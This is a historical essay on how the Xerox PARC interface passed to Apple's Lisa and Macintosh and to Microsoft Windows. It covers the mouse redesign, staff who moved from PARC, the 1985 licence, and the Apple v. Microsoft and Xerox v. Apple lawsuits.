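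Apple could not have copied the method from PARC, because PARC did not have one. But the demonstration led Atkinson to believe that PARC had solved the problem, and this mistaken belief kept him looking until he found a solution himself. An engineer who thinks a nearby laboratory has solved a problem will blame their own first attempts and try again, rather than decide that the problem has no practical solution and move on.

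Atkinson later said he was able to do it "because I didn't know it couldn't be done." That explanation is doubtful, since nothing suggests that PARC had tried and failed, and Pike solved the same problem within a few years. It also depends on Atkinson's report of his own beliefs, though Tesler, who had watched him during the demonstration and then worked with him daily, gave the Computer History Museum a similar account. Tesler said that Atkinson did what he thought Xerox had done, and sometimes did better where he was mistaken.

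Seeing that a problem can be solved is most useful to someone who is already stuck on it. Thousands of people saw the Alto in the 1970s, but very few of them went on to build one.

### Rebuilding the mouse

Apple's engineers could see what a mouse did within a minute of watching one, but making one that Apple could sell took over a year. Most of the work was fixing faults that a demonstration would not reveal.

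Jobs gave the work to Hovey-Kelley, a small design firm in Palo Alto. Dean Hovey, one of its founders, recalled in Stanford University's *Interview with Dean Hovey* that he went to see Jobs with a list of product ideas. Jobs cut him off and told him to build a mouse, which Hovey had never heard of. Hovey believed Jobs had been at PARC on the previous two days, but his memo from the time, Hovey (1980), in *Hovey-Kelley and the Mouse*, dates the conversation to early January, probably a few weeks after Jobs's visit. Apple did not open a formal project until April, when word came that the Lisa would need a mouse. It then had a second firm develop a competing design.

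Hovey bought roll-on deodorants for their plastic balls and a butter dish for the body, and built a crude model over a weekend to show his partners.

The memo lists what Apple wanted by June 1980. The mouse was to work without a special pad, and Jobs had told Hovey that he wanted to use it on his Levi's. It was also to have three buttons, detect movements of a hundredth of an inch, and be reliable and cheap to make.

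PARC's mouse needed a pad. It rolled on a steel ball that also carried the weight of the case, and the pressure caused friction inside the mouse. On a smooth surface, the ball therefore tended to slide instead of turning, and the pointer stopped following the hand. Dirt made the friction worse, and the owner needed a screwdriver to get the dirt out.

Hovey found the answer by watching balls roll off his desk, since the office floor sloped. They rolled without slipping because nothing was pressing on them. He put his fingers around a ball and saw that if the mouse's case rested on the table instead of on the ball, the ball could turn freely, and the mouse could track its motion with only a light touch at the sides.

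The next problem was to turn that motion into a signal. PARC's mouse used metal brushes, which were expensive and wore out. Jim Sachs, another designer, placed two small rollers against the ball's equator, a quarter turn apart, so that one turned when the mouse moved sideways and the other when it moved forwards or back. Each roller spun a slotted wheel between a tiny lamp and a light detector. As the wheel turned, its slots let through flashes of light, which the computer counted to measure how far the mouse had moved. A third roller, on a spring, kept the ball in contact with the other two.

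All this worked only if the parts stayed aligned to within thousandths of an inch, even after someone dropped the mouse. According to Invention & Technology, Sachs doubted that anyone could mass-produce it. His colleague Jim Yurchenco spent several weeks designing a single piece of moulded plastic, nicknamed the ribcage, that held everything in position. The mould was hard to make, but with it, untrained workers could snap the parts in. Yurchenco also designed a ring on the underside that the owner could remove by hand to clean the ball.

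*Creating the first usable mouse*, by IDEO, the firm that grew out of Hovey-Kelley, says that Apple needed a mouse for less than 10% of the cost of earlier ones. That is true only if the $10 to $35 Apple meant to spend on making a mouse is compared with the $400 Xerox's customers paid. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Lawrence G. “Larry” Tesler* (2013), Tesler put the cost of making PARC's mouse at about $50. On Tesler's figure, Jobs was asking for an ambitious cut of 30% to 80%.

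When Tesler reached Apple in July 1980, he found that the mouse's designers had not thought about its cord. A limp cord got under the mouse, and a stiff one pushed it across the table when the user let go. He asked for about ten cords of different springiness and tried them one at a time. The button worried him more. An engineer assured him that it would survive 40,000 presses, which the engineer thought was enough for years because he imagined people typing for an hour and then using the mouse to make perhaps 15 corrections. Tesler asked whether he had ever seen anyone use a mouse. At Tesler's estimate of ten presses a minute, a user would reach 40,000 in less than nine working days. Apple found a longer-lasting button for under a dollar more.

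### What former PARC staff brought

Tesler decided to leave Xerox some months after the demonstrations. He told the Computer History Museum that Apple's managers had asked him better questions than Xerox's ever had. He tried one last time to interest Xerox in a portable computer he had helped build, but the executive he was due to see cancelled. Apple put him in a new three-person research group, which met once, concluded that Apple already had more ideas than it could use, and disbanded. All three went to work on the Lisa.

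Tom Malloy, who had helped write Bravo at PARC, had moved to Apple before him. Malloy arrived in late 1979, after working at another company, and took charge of the Lisa's word processor.

Apple had its employees sign a promise not to reveal other companies' secrets, and by Tesler's account they took it seriously. Those who had come from Xerox could talk about Smalltalk and Bravo, which Apple had seen, but not about the unreleased Star. Tesler asked two or three of them what they did when a colleague suggested something that was already in Xerox's unreleased designs. "We react. We don't initiate," they said. They never proposed a Xerox solution, but if someone else thought of it independently and they thought it was good, they said so.

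The rule was honest, but it still let information through. Atkinson showed his designs to groups that included several people from Xerox. If he described two ways of doing something and they preferred one, he learned which was more likely to work without anyone breaking a promise. It is impossible to say how often this happened. Their reactions would have been most useful on details, where there were many options and a wrong choice could waste weeks.

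When the team could not agree, it ran tests. Apple was hiring perhaps 20 people a week, and Tesler asked the staff who ran orientation to find newcomers who had never used a computer. There were usually five or six. He tried to book them for their second or third day, before they had picked up habits from the Apple II. Atkinson often stayed up all night programming two versions of a feature, Tesler tried them on three people during the day, and by late afternoon they had an answer. Apple was in part rediscovering what Xerox already knew, though each test needed only three people. Tesler believed for years that he had introduced such testing to Apple, until he learned that a colleague, Chris Espinosa, had done it for the Apple II.

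The tests did not always reproduce Xerox's results. PARC's mouse had three buttons, and beginners in Apple's tests kept asking which one to press. Three buttons gave experienced users only a slight advantage, so Apple settled on one. Johnson, Roberts and colleagues (1989) write in *The Xerox Star* that in Xerox's own studies a single button cured the confusion, but people made too many mistakes selecting text, so the Star had two.

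Tesler explained the difference to the Computer History Museum. With one button, a user selects a passage by pressing at the start, dragging to the end and letting go. Because hands wobble and the mice of the time were crude, the pointer kept straying into the line above or below and selecting the wrong words. At PARC, Tesler had devised a trick for the text editor Gypsy that was also used in Smalltalk. While the user dragged sideways, the software ignored vertical drift until the pointer was more than halfway into the next line. The Star's designers had rejected the trick because it was not perfect. Tesler brought it to Apple, where it helped make a single button practical.

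A demonstration hardly ever passes on this kind of knowledge. Apple's visitors could have watched Tesler select text at PARC all afternoon without noticing the trick, because all it did was prevent mistakes. The one-button mouse, Apple's most visible departure from PARC, relied partly on something Tesler had worked out there.

Tesler also persuaded Apple to adopt cut and paste, which he had developed for Gypsy. Horn considered it the one Macintosh feature identical to its counterpart in Smalltalk. Raskin thought his own team might have reached the same style of editing independently. Apple extended it to work between programs. When a user copied a chart, the Lisa stored it in several forms, from a full drawing down to plain text, and the receiving program used the richest form it could handle.

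Tesler also brought object-oriented programming, the method behind Smalltalk, to Apple. Smalltalk itself was too slow for Apple to use. A few years later, when the Lisa badly needed more programs, Tesler's team added objects to Pascal, the language Apple had used for most of the Lisa's software, and built a kit of ready-made parts for programmers. One outside company finished a product with the kit, and Apple cancelled the Lisa within about a week of the announcement. Apple then used the same approach in a kit for the Macintosh.

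### The Star and the return of icons

Raskin made the harshest charge. He told Stanford that the Lisa "stole things from Star right and left", including people, ideas and the exact names of fonts.

Raskin was no more neutral than the Lisa's engineers. Jobs joined the Macintosh project in January 1981, and Raskin resigned from Apple in March 1982. For years afterwards, Raskin argued that the Lisa had taken its best ideas from his own project. The font names may have an innocent explanation, since they could have come on the tape that Xerox sent Apple. Apple did hire people from Xerox, but Tesler, who came from PARC, said that few of his colleagues there knew how the Star worked inside, because a separate division had built it.

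Tesler was certain that ideas from Smalltalk influenced the Lisa but seriously doubted that the Star's did. Instead of cut and paste, the Star had a Move key that put the machine into a mode until the user chose a destination, and Tesler had spent years campaigning against modes. The Star's designers also prevented its main windows from overlapping, because they had found that people wasted time rearranging windows to remove the overlap. mprove likewise judges that Apple developed the Lisa almost independently of the Star.

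Icons are the best case for the Star's influence. Perkins and colleagues considered them in late 1980, when they had to decide how users would find, move and delete documents. One plan had folders, disks drawn as desk drawers, and a wastebasket. They rejected it without building a detailed model because the Lisa's screen measured only 12 inches diagonally, and they expected people to lose the wastebasket under their documents.

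Their next attempt borrowed directly from PARC. It resembled the Smalltalk browser, which shows lists of categories above the selected item, and colleagues found it too abstract for office workers. A version with more prompting followed in 1981. It was fairly efficient, but users had to answer so many questions that the team named it the Twenty Questions Filer.

A few dissatisfied engineers secretly looked for something better and asked Atkinson to help. He remembered a system at MIT in which the user flew over a map of information. They also found a proposal from IBM for an office drawn in pictures, which IBM had never built. At about the same time, Xerox announced the Star, a real product with icons. Perkins and colleagues write that the Star seemed to give "further validity" to icons. By March 1982 the engineers had a formal proposal, and by July they had a working version that colleagues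 could use. In tests, people learned and worked no faster with icons than with the Twenty Questions Filer, but nobody preferred the Filer, and some found icons more fun. Apple announced the Lisa in January 1983 with icons on its screen.

The Star was thus a second existence proof. Apple's engineers had already considered icons and decided against them, and seeing another company sell a machine that used them helped change their minds. Apple still had to solve the problem that had worried its engineers, which was how to fit icons and full-sized documents on a small screen. Xerox's designers had not faced that problem because their screen was larger.

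The idea for Apple's 1980 wastebasket may have come from PARC. In 1973, Tesler and his PARC colleague Jeff Rulifson had sketched a computer screen that looked like an office, with a desk, file drawers and a wastebasket on the floor. Tesler was at Apple by late 1980 and may have mentioned the sketch there. But Apple's requirements for the Lisa already mentioned icons in April 1980, before he arrived. Tesler also pointed out that another company later drew a very similar office without having seen the sketch, which he explained by saying that both had seen offices.

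### Feature by feature

The origins of most features are clearer than the popular arguments suggest, though dragging and menus remain in dispute.

| Feature | Before Apple | What Apple changed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | Engelbart's group at SRI, then PARC | One button, a free-rolling ball, optical sensing, no pad | Strong; Hovey described the project in 1980 |
| Overlapping windows | PARC, 1973 | Programs can draw in windows that are partly covered | Strong; Perkins and colleagues admit the borrowing, and Pike supports the difference |
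| Menus | PARC's menus popped up where the user was working | A permanent bar across the top of the screen, from which menus drop down | Fair; Raskin and Horn gave conflicting credit for pull-down menus |
| Dragging | PARC, for selecting text and moving windows | Dragging down a menu to choose a command, and dragging icons to file documents | Weak; recollections conflict |
| Icons | Sketches at PARC, an IBM proposal, the Star | Made to work on a 12-inch screen, after an early rejection | Strong on dates, weaker on who influenced whom |
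| Desktop | Alan Kay and others at PARC, then the Star | Small icons and full-sized documents on one desktop | Fair; mostly the engineers' own accounts |
| Cut and paste | Tesler at PARC | Copying between different programs | Strong; Tesler and Horn agree on the origin |

Raskin and Horn both wrote that Apple had invented dragging. Raskin said he devised it because he found that PARC's method, one click to pick something up and another to put it down, led to errors. They can't be entirely right, because Tesler's trick for shaky hands would have had no purpose at PARC unless people there already selected text by dragging. Tesler also remembered Ingalls dragging windows across the screen in front of Jobs. Their claim is more plausible for menus and files.

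In his essay, Horn credits the Lisa group with pull-down menus. Raskin credited Atkinson, but later reported that Horn had corrected him, saying Xerox had them first. The menu bar at the top of the screen, which Hsu lists among the Lisa's crucial design decisions, is more likely to have originated at Apple.

The Macintosh, which Apple announced in January 1984, received most of this through the Lisa. Andy Hertzfeld, who was in charge of the Macintosh's interface, said of the Lisa's features, in a remark quoted by Siegler, "Anything Bill Atkinson did, I took, and nothing else." The Lisa also borrowed from the Macintosh. Horn wrote that the Macintosh team came up with dragging files from place to place and showed a prototype to the Lisa group, which then built its own version. Horn had joined PARC's Smalltalk group as a student in 1973, and Tesler later recruited him to Apple.

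## How did the interface reach Microsoft, and why did the courts not stop it?

Like Apple, Microsoft hired from PARC. Charles Simonyi, who created the Bravo word processor there with Butler Lampson, joined Microsoft in 1981 and led development of the programs that became Word and Excel. Microsoft also learned from Apple, which let it work with the unfinished Macintosh from January 1982 so that it could write software for the machine. Microsoft later sold Windows, which brought windows, icons and a mouse to the cheaper computers that ran its operating system. Apple sued Microsoft over Windows in 1988, and Xerox sued Apple in 1989, but neither suit stopped anyone from selling a graphical interface.

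### What Simonyi took with him

Bravo, a text editor for the Alto, began as a way around office politics, according to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Charles Simonyi* (2008). Another PARC project was already developing an office system on different computers, so nobody could openly propose an editor for the Alto. But Simonyi needed a project for his doctoral thesis, and nobody objected to his writing an editor for that. He named it Bravo because it was the second experiment in the thesis, after Alpha.

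Bravo showed a document on the screen much as it would look on paper. In the standard demonstration, the team edited a memo on the Alto and then laid a copy printed on transparent film over the screen. One visitor responded with a television comedian's catchphrase, "what you see is what you get", and its initials, WYSIWYG, became the name for this kind of software.

Visitors could see that Bravo was quick, but a demonstration would not have revealed the method that made it so, which Simonyi knew. An editor that stores a document as one long run of characters has to shift everything after the cursor whenever the user inserts a word. Bravo kept a list of pieces instead. If someone inserted five characters in the middle of a 10,000-character document, Bravo left the original text where it was and listed three pieces: the first 5,000 characters, the five new ones, and the other 5,000. Lampson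 had suggested the method, which came from an earlier editor.

He also knew which of Bravo's early ideas had failed. Tesler told the Computer History Museum that a user could erase a whole document by typing the word "edit" in command mode. The E selected the entire document, the D deleted it, the I switched to inserting text, and the T was inserted as the only text. Bravo could undo only the last step, so the document was lost unless the user had saved it. After Simonyi watched people use Gypsy, Tesler's modeless editor, he began to remove modes from Bravo. By Tesler's account, the resulting version, Bravo X, evolved into Microsoft Word.

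Simonyi left Xerox because he could not get his ideas into products. In 1975 he had written memos about what personal computers might do, including a program in which changing one figure would update every other figure that depended on it. Nothing came of them, partly, he thought, because he was a poor salesman. By the end of the decade he was working on the Star, mostly because he had no alternative, and thought the project was far too big to succeed. Then a former colleague showed him VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet, on an Apple II. PARC's researchers had chuckled at cheap computers, but this one was running the kind of program Simonyi had only hinted at in a memo.

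He asked Bob Metcalfe, Ethernet's main inventor, where he should go. Over lunch, Metcalfe wrote a list of companies with Bill Gates of Microsoft at the top. "I don't know why," Simonyi told The Register (2011). In the autumn of 1980, while in Seattle to look after some Altos at Boeing, he visited Microsoft, believing that Metcalfe had arranged a meeting. Metcalfe had not, but Microsoft was small and short of talent, and Simonyi met its senior people anyway. Gates drove him to the airport. At a later meeting, Simonyi presented a plan for Microsoft to sell word processors, spreadsheets and other programs with graphical interfaces worldwide.

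The papers Simonyi showed Microsoft on that first visit were published articles about Xerox's systems. His experience made him valuable, and Edwards (2015), in *VC&G Anthology Interview*, writes that Microsoft hired him largely because of Bravo. Simonyi recalled wanting to combine the energy of the personal computer business with "my knowledge", then corrected himself to "the knowledge in my head". Xerox had paid for much of that knowledge but had no way to keep it when he left.

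Some of that knowledge was about customers. Xerox had installed an Alto and a laser printer in the US Capitol, where a government employee who normally set pages in hot metal showed Simonyi a handsome page of the *Congressional Record* that Bravo should have been unable to produce. The man had positioned each item by hand, using a feature meant for debugging. When Simonyi told him that this was cheating, he replied that it was much better than using hot metal. Simonyi concluded that people would gladly use an imperfect product if it improved on what they had.

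### Windows before and after the Macintosh

Microsoft did not get the idea of a graphical interface from the Macintosh. *Doing Windows, Part 2*, an article on the computer history website The Digital Antiquarian, dates the start of Windows to September 1981, four months before Microsoft began work on Macintosh software. The project, first called Interface Manager, was to put a graphical layer on top of MS-DOS, Microsoft's typed-command operating system for the IBM personal computer. The Xerox Star was already on the market when the project began.

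The Digital Antiquarian's *Doing Windows, Part 6* (2018) points out that the first version of Windows, released in late 1985, had drop-down menus like the Macintosh's and similar small programs, including a calculator, a notepad and a control panel. Members of the Windows team also said that Neil Konzen, a Microsoft programmer who knew the Macintosh intimately, had copied parts of its internal structure so closely that he reproduced some of its bugs. This is hearsay, but a shared bug is better evidence of copying than a shared feature, because programmers working independently are unlikely to make the same mistake.

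Tandy Trower, who led the Windows project from 1985 to 1988, denied intending to copy the Macintosh and said the two systems looked alike because both descended from the Alto and the Star. That explains why both had windows and a mouse, but not why the drop-down menus in Windows resembled Apple's more than anything at PARC. Trower also arrived after much of the design was in place.

Windows inherited its original window layout directly from Xerox. Scott MacGregor, a leading designer of the Star, had moved to Microsoft to guide the project, and the first version of Windows arranged its windows side by side like tiles, much as the Star did. Users disliked the tiling more than anything else about the first version. In the second version, Microsoft switched to overlapping windows like the Macintosh's but kept some choices of its own, such as a two-button mouse and a separate row of menus at the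 top of each window.

The best-known comment on this comes from Andy Hertzfeld, the Macintosh programmer, who recalled a confrontation between Jobs and Gates over Windows. MetaFilter's *Mac Folklore* (2004) quotes a version from Hertzfeld's website in which Gates tells Jobs that "we both had this rich neighbor named Xerox", and that Jobs went in to steal the television, found that somebody else had taken it, and complained that this was unfair. In the more familiar version, Gates breaks in and finds that Jobs got there first, so the exact wording is unreliable. The comparison leaves out Apple's own work, which Microsoft had been studying for years.

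### The licence Apple signed in 1985

Apple at first seemed relaxed about imitators. Digital Research, an older software company, wrote a graphical layer for MS-DOS called GEM after one of its programmers took a Macintosh home and saw his wife's reaction. "We copied it exactly," he said later. When the company showed GEM at a trade fair in late 1984, Jobs congratulated the team. By the following summer Jobs was losing control to John Sculley, Apple's chief executive, and Apple threatened to sue. Digital Research could not afford a long case, so it paid Apple an undisclosed sum and agreed to remove the trash can, the disk icons and the button that closed a window. The Digital Antiquarian says the episode frightened off most of the outside programmers GEM needed.

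Sculley tried the same threat on Microsoft that autumn, but Apple needed Microsoft. Apple was selling about 20,000 Macintoshes a month, a fifth of what it had planned, and Microsoft's new Excel spreadsheet was one of the best reasons to buy one. The older Apple II was keeping Apple in business, and it depended on Microsoft's version of the programming language BASIC. Gates said that if Apple sued, he would withdraw Microsoft's Macintosh programs and refuse to renew the BASIC licence. Most of Sculley's managers thought Gates was bluffing. "I'm not ready to bloody the company," Sculley said, and he signed an agreement in November 1985. Apple also had to abandon its own, better version of BASIC for the Macintosh.

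The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, recorded the terms in its decision on the lawsuit that followed, *Apple Computer, Inc. v Microsoft Corp* (1994). Microsoft acknowledged that the "visual displays" in Windows 1.0 were derivative works, meaning they were based on Apple's displays for the Lisa and Macintosh. In return, Apple let Microsoft use "these derivative works in present and future software programs" without paying royalties, and license them to other companies.

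In return, Apple could use any new displays that Microsoft created for Windows over the next five years. Microsoft also promised an improved Word for the Macintosh and agreed to delay versions of Excel for other computers. These promises were worth having because Apple was short of Macintosh software, but they would soon run out, while the licence Apple had given Microsoft was permanent.

Apple's lawyers had seen the danger, and their first draft stated that the licence would not cover "any appearance, look, feel, visual feature or operation" beyond what was already in Windows. Microsoft rejected that sentence, and Apple signed without it. Gates seems to have thought some limits remained, because he warned colleagues in a memo to "be careful not to take additional things from apple screens". But by then Microsoft had permission to reuse, in any later product, almost everything it had already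 taken.

### Apple v. Microsoft

Apple sued Microsoft on 17 March 1988, after Microsoft had released a second version of Windows with overlapping windows. Gates heard about the suit from a journalist. He had met Sculley the day before, and Sculley had not mentioned it. Apple also sued Hewlett-Packard over NewWave, a program that ran on top of Windows and made it look even more like a Macintosh. The case later grew to include Windows 3.0, which made Windows a great commercial success.

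Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, but anyone may use the idea itself. The Ninth Circuit relied on an 1879 case about a book that explained a new bookkeeping system. The author could not stop other people from using ledgers ruled in the same way, because the copyright covered only the explanation of the system. Idea and expression are harder to separate in a graphical interface, since the picture of a trash can is also the control that deletes a file.

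Apple's lawyers argued that the judge should compare the two companies' interfaces as wholes, as users saw them, and ask whether they were substantially similar. People called this the "look and feel" argument. Microsoft wanted the judge to consider one feature at a time. The trial judges did so, and in September 1994 the appeals court agreed with them.

Apple first listed the features that it thought Microsoft had copied. The court then excluded those that Apple had licensed or that copyright did not protect. Finally, the court decided, based on how much was left, how similar the two products had to be for Microsoft to be liable.

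The licence alone covered more than 90% of the disputed features in Windows and two-thirds of those in NewWave. The remaining Windows features were overlapping windows and some changes to how icons looked and moved. The court treated these as ideas, or as obvious ways to carry them out. It reasoned that a programmer who wants to show several windows can either tile them or let them overlap, so Apple could not own overlapping. Likewise, an icon for a document will naturally look like a page. Hardware also limited some choices. Many computers were too slow to redraw a window's contents while the user dragged it, so programmers had to move an outline or something similar.

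Apple also had trouble showing that the ideas were its own. The court wrote that the desktop "concededly came from Xerox". Apple admitted borrowing heavily from the Star's icons and from an IBM research report called Pictureworld. This admission is stronger evidence of the Star's influence than any of the engineers' recollections, because it hurt Apple's case.

An original arrangement of unprotected parts can still qualify for copyright. But the court held that when so many of the parts are free for others to use, the protection is "thin", and only a "virtually identical" copy infringes it. Windows was plainly not identical to the Macintosh. Apple chose not to ask a jury to decide the question under that standard, and the court entered judgment for Microsoft. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 1995, according to The Digital Antiquarian's *Doing Windows, Part 8*.

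The licence did the most damage to Apple's case, but Apple would probably have won little even without it. Apple could have claimed its particular drawings and animations. In NewWave, a few such details survived the court's filtering, including a rectangle that seemed to zoom outwards as an icon opened into a window. But Microsoft could have redrawn these details, as Digital Research did with GEM, and kept the windows, icons and menus. By signing the licence, Apple also gave up the chance to frighten Microsoft's supporters with the kind of threat that had driven outside programmers away from GEM without ever being tested in court.

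Delay also favoured Microsoft. In 1986, two years before Apple sued, a federal appeals court in another region had interpreted software copyright broadly, protecting everything in a program that was not necessary to its basic purpose. In 1992, a different appeals court adopted a filtering test much like the one that defeated Apple. Neither ruling bound the judges in California, but Apple might have fared better with a quick decision. By 1994 Windows was so widespread that Hertzfeld, quoted in The Digital Antiquarian's *The Deal of the Century (or, The Alliance of Losers)*, thought the Macintosh had achieved everything its makers wanted, "even though it reaches most people these days as Windows".

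### Xerox v. Apple

While Apple was accusing Microsoft of taking its interface, Xerox accused Apple of taking the same interface from Xerox, and sued on 14 December 1989. Tech Monitor, a trade news service, reported that Xerox wanted $100 million in royalties that other companies had paid to Apple, and $50 million for damage to its business.

Xerox's allegations put Apple in an awkward position because Apple's reply, that copyright covers only the expression of ideas, was close to Microsoft's argument against it. According to Tech Monitor, Apple remarked that the allegations resembled Microsoft's and Hewlett-Packard's defences. Sculley had not helped by writing in his 1987 autobiography that the Macintosh was "largely a conduit for technology" from Xerox.

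Hiltzik, in a column carried by ArcaMax, writes that the 1979 demonstration inspired both lawsuits. But Xerox's case depended mainly on the Star rather than Smalltalk, the main exhibit at the demonstration. The complaint did not allege that Xerox had ever published Smalltalk or registered its copyright. Without registration, Xerox could not sue over Smalltalk under copyright law. Xerox had put a copyright notice on the Star in April 1981 and registered its copyright in 1986.

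Judge Vaughn Walker of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California announced his decision on 23 March 1990 and explained it the following month in *Xerox Corp. v. Apple Computer, Inc.* (1990). At that stage, he had to assume that Xerox's factual claims were true. His account therefore follows Xerox's, and parts of it are doubtful. In it, Jobs visits PARC in November 1979 and Apple starts the Lisa after June 1981, when Xerox licensed Smalltalk to Apple, although the Lisa project was two years old by then.

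Xerox made six claims, none of them for copyright infringement. It asked Walker to do the following:

- declare that Xerox was the sole owner of the Star's display, including every feature that also appeared in Apple's products (count I);
- order the Copyright Office to strike out Apple's registrations for the Lisa and the Macintosh, on the grounds that Apple had used Xerox's work unlawfully and had failed to disclose it (counts II and III);
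- award damages for unfair competition under California and federal law (counts IV and V);
- make Apple hand over what it had gained (count VI).

Xerox wanted the court to rule on who owned the Star. Its lawyer compared this to a landowner asking a court to confirm who holds the title instead of suing a neighbour for trespass. Xerox said that only Sun Microsystems and Metaphor Computer Systems had taken licences for the Star's display, because other companies were afraid that Apple would sue them. A declaration of ownership would have reassured those companies in a way that damages would not.

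The Digital Antiquarian gives a simpler reason: Xerox had waited too long to sue for infringement. The Lisa had come out in 1983, and US law allows three years. The time limit may well have influenced Xerox's lawyers, but Walker did not mention it, and Apple was still selling Macintoshes in 1989, so Xerox might have had a claim over recent sales. Xerox would also have had to prove that Apple had copied the Star's protected expression and not just its ideas. Walker noticed that the complaint never directly alleged that Apple had copied the Star.

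Walker dismissed five of the six claims. Congress had given copyright owners a list of remedies, and cancelling another company's registration was not on it. "Remedies not provided are remedies not intended," he wrote. The California claims failed because they were complaints about copying, and federal copyright law overrides state law on that subject. Federal unfair competition law covers misleading customers about who made a product, and Xerox did not claim that anyone had bought a Macintosh thinking that Xerox made it. Walker thought Xerox's real grievance was that Apple had done better, and he noted that federal law offers no relief for "commercial disappointment". He wrote that if Apple had copied the Star, Xerox should sue for infringement.

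Xerox's claim of ownership survived for the time being. A court can declare ownership only if there is a real dispute, but Apple had not threatened Xerox or either of its licensees. Walker gave Xerox until 27 April to show evidence that it had reason to fear a lawsuit, and set a hearing for September. Xerox said it would appeal against the rest of the ruling, Tech Monitor reported.

Walker's ruling did not clear Apple of copying the Star. He never reached that question.

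### Patents and trade secrets

A patent could have protected what copyright did not, because patents cover how an invention works. *Look And Feel In Computer Software*, an early-1990s legal article, notes that once a company has published a useful feature, federal law allows only a patent to protect the function itself. If Xerox had patented overlapping windows in the mid-1970s, the patent would have lasted 17 years, long enough to cover the Lisa, the Macintosh and the first three versions of Windows.

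Tesler told the Computer History Museum that PARC had not done this because it was unclear at the time what anyone could patent in computing, and people generally believed that only hardware qualified. That belief turned out to be wrong, but PARC could not simply apply later for the patents it had missed. US law gave inventors one year to apply after they had described an invention in print or put it into public use. PARC had been demonstrating the Alto since the mid-1970s, and some of its papers were in print before Apple's visit. Even a prompt application might have produced only narrow patents, since some of the ideas came from Engelbart's group.

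Trade secret law offered even less protection for anything visible on the screen. It covers valuable information only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, which PARC had not done with the Alto. Xerox had a better claim to secrecy over the fuller demonstration of Smalltalk, but its management had ordered the researchers to give that demonstration to Apple. Most of what Jobs had seen was public by the end of 1981. That year, PARC's researchers described much of Smalltalk's programming environment in *Byte*, a popular computer magazine, and Xerox put the Star on sale.

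The hidden parts of the software could remain secret for longer. For example, the former Xerox employees at Apple refused to discuss the unreleased Star. Simonyi's case was less clear, because he could hardly have forgotten how Bravo worked when he started on Word. The law generally lets people use the skill they gain in a job but not their former employer's secrets, and technology companies still sue one another over the distinction. Neither Simonyi nor Tesler mentions any objection from Xerox.

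Tesler's story about Adam Osborne shows how casually PARC sometimes treated unreleased work. Tesler had helped build the NoteTaker, a portable prototype. By his account, Osborne spent hours in a PARC conference room facing a picture of it on the wall, and a few months later announced a computer that looked just like it. Tesler inferred the connection, saying, "We can only imagine what went through his head." A picture could have shown Osborne the machine's shape, but not its circuit design. If he did copy the shape from the picture, Xerox would have struggled to call it a secret.

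Xerox could also have used a contract to stop Apple from using ideas that copyright does not protect. In 1979 it could have asked Apple for such a promise in return for seeing the research, but its complaint ten years later suggests that it did not. Xerox's lawyers tried six different claims against Apple, several of them far-fetched, and none was for breach of contract or misuse of a trade secret. They may have thought it was too late to sue over a promise made in 1979, but the simpler explanation is that Apple never made one.

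## Did Xerox lose by letting Apple in?

Most people who tell the PARC story say that Xerox gave away the personal computer. Kastelle (2011), in *The Problem with Fitting New Ideas Into Old Business Models*, gives the usual account, in which PARC produced a series of remarkable inventions, Xerox failed badly at selling them, and companies such as Apple and Adobe made the money. After the journalist Malcolm Gladwell retold the story in *The New Yorker*, three PARC staff wrote a reply in which they conceded that the legend was basically true, according to Xconomy's *PARC Fires Back at New Yorker, Claiming Old Apple Legend Misses Point* (2011). Elmer-DeWitt (2011), in *How Apple made the mouse*, took Apple's side, arguing that Jobs had paid for the ideas with 100,000 shares. Xerox paid cash for those shares, so that isn't quite right either.

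Xerox failed to become an important maker of personal computers, but the December 1979 demonstrations probably had little to do with it. The Star was selling badly well before Apple offered anything similar.

### What the visit cost Xerox

Adele Goldberg had warned that Xerox was about to show its research to a competitor, and a year later Apple named Xerox as a likely competitor in its prospectus. Apple also warned investors that it might lack the money, distribution or technical knowledge to compete with such firms. Such warnings are common in prospectuses, but Apple had good reason for this one. Its sales that year were $117 million, while Xerox's had already reached $2.5 billion in 1972.

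Xerox's clearest loss was Larry Tesler, who had spent years learning what confuses beginners and took that knowledge to Apple. Xerox might have lost him anyway, since he had looked into working at Apple before the visit.

Apple also gained time, at most about 20 months. Xerox put the Star on sale in April 1981, 16 months after the demonstrations, and PARC's researchers described Smalltalk in *Byte* that August. Apple's engineers could have learned most of what they saw at PARC from these sources instead. If waiting for them had delayed the Lisa by the full 20 months, Apple would have announced it in the autumn of 1984 instead of January 1983. The saving was probably smaller, because some of Apple's engineers already knew PARC's published work.

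Even the Star's influence on Apple did not depend on the 1979 deal. Johnson and colleagues quote an interview in which Tesler said the Lisa team had no Star to work with but looked at one when Xerox announced it at a computer trade show. The team switched to icons a few months later. Xerox could have prevented this influence only by not selling the Star.

### Why the Star sold badly

Xerox had the market for this kind of computer to itself for 21 months. Johnson and colleagues, several of whom had designed the Star, write that the trade press praised it but early sales fell short of Xerox's hopes. They add that work to improve it began almost at once.

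The Star's most obvious problem was its price. Its designers put the cost of a workstation with software at $16,500. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom (2002), in *The Role of the Business Model in Capturing Value from Innovation*, give $16,995 and add that the network and a shared printer brought the cost for three users to over $100,000, or more than $33,000 each. A typical Apple II cost between $1,850 and $5,000. The designers had set the Star's price close to that of shared minicomputers and dedicated word processors, but later decided this was the wrong comparison because the Star was competing with personal computers for desk space.

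The Star had problems besides its price. It came with a fixed set of programs that did not include a spreadsheet, and customers could not add one. A spreadsheet had impressed Charles Simonyi on an Apple II, and such programs were bringing small computers into businesses. The designers had built the Star as a single piece of software in which every part depended on the others, which made it consistent to use but hard to correct, extend or speed up. It was also slow, and they regretted never having set firm targets for its speed. ViewPoint, the software for the Star's successor, fixed much of this in 1985, a year after the Macintosh came out. Customers could choose their own programs, including a spreadsheet and software for the IBM PC, and the basic machine cost $6,340.

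*A Tribute to Apple's STAR Marketing* (Danish, 1984) describes a computer show where Xerox's and Apple's displays stood side by side. In 20 minutes, Danish saw one interested prospect at the Xerox Star, while Apple's stand usually had at least a dozen onlookers. He guessed that Xerox had sold fewer than 10,000 machines. This is weak evidence about sales, because he was writing for a Macintosh club's newsletter about one thinly attended show. His main complaint was that Xerox had made new programs very easy to learn but then kept other companies from writing any, and the designers made the same complaint.

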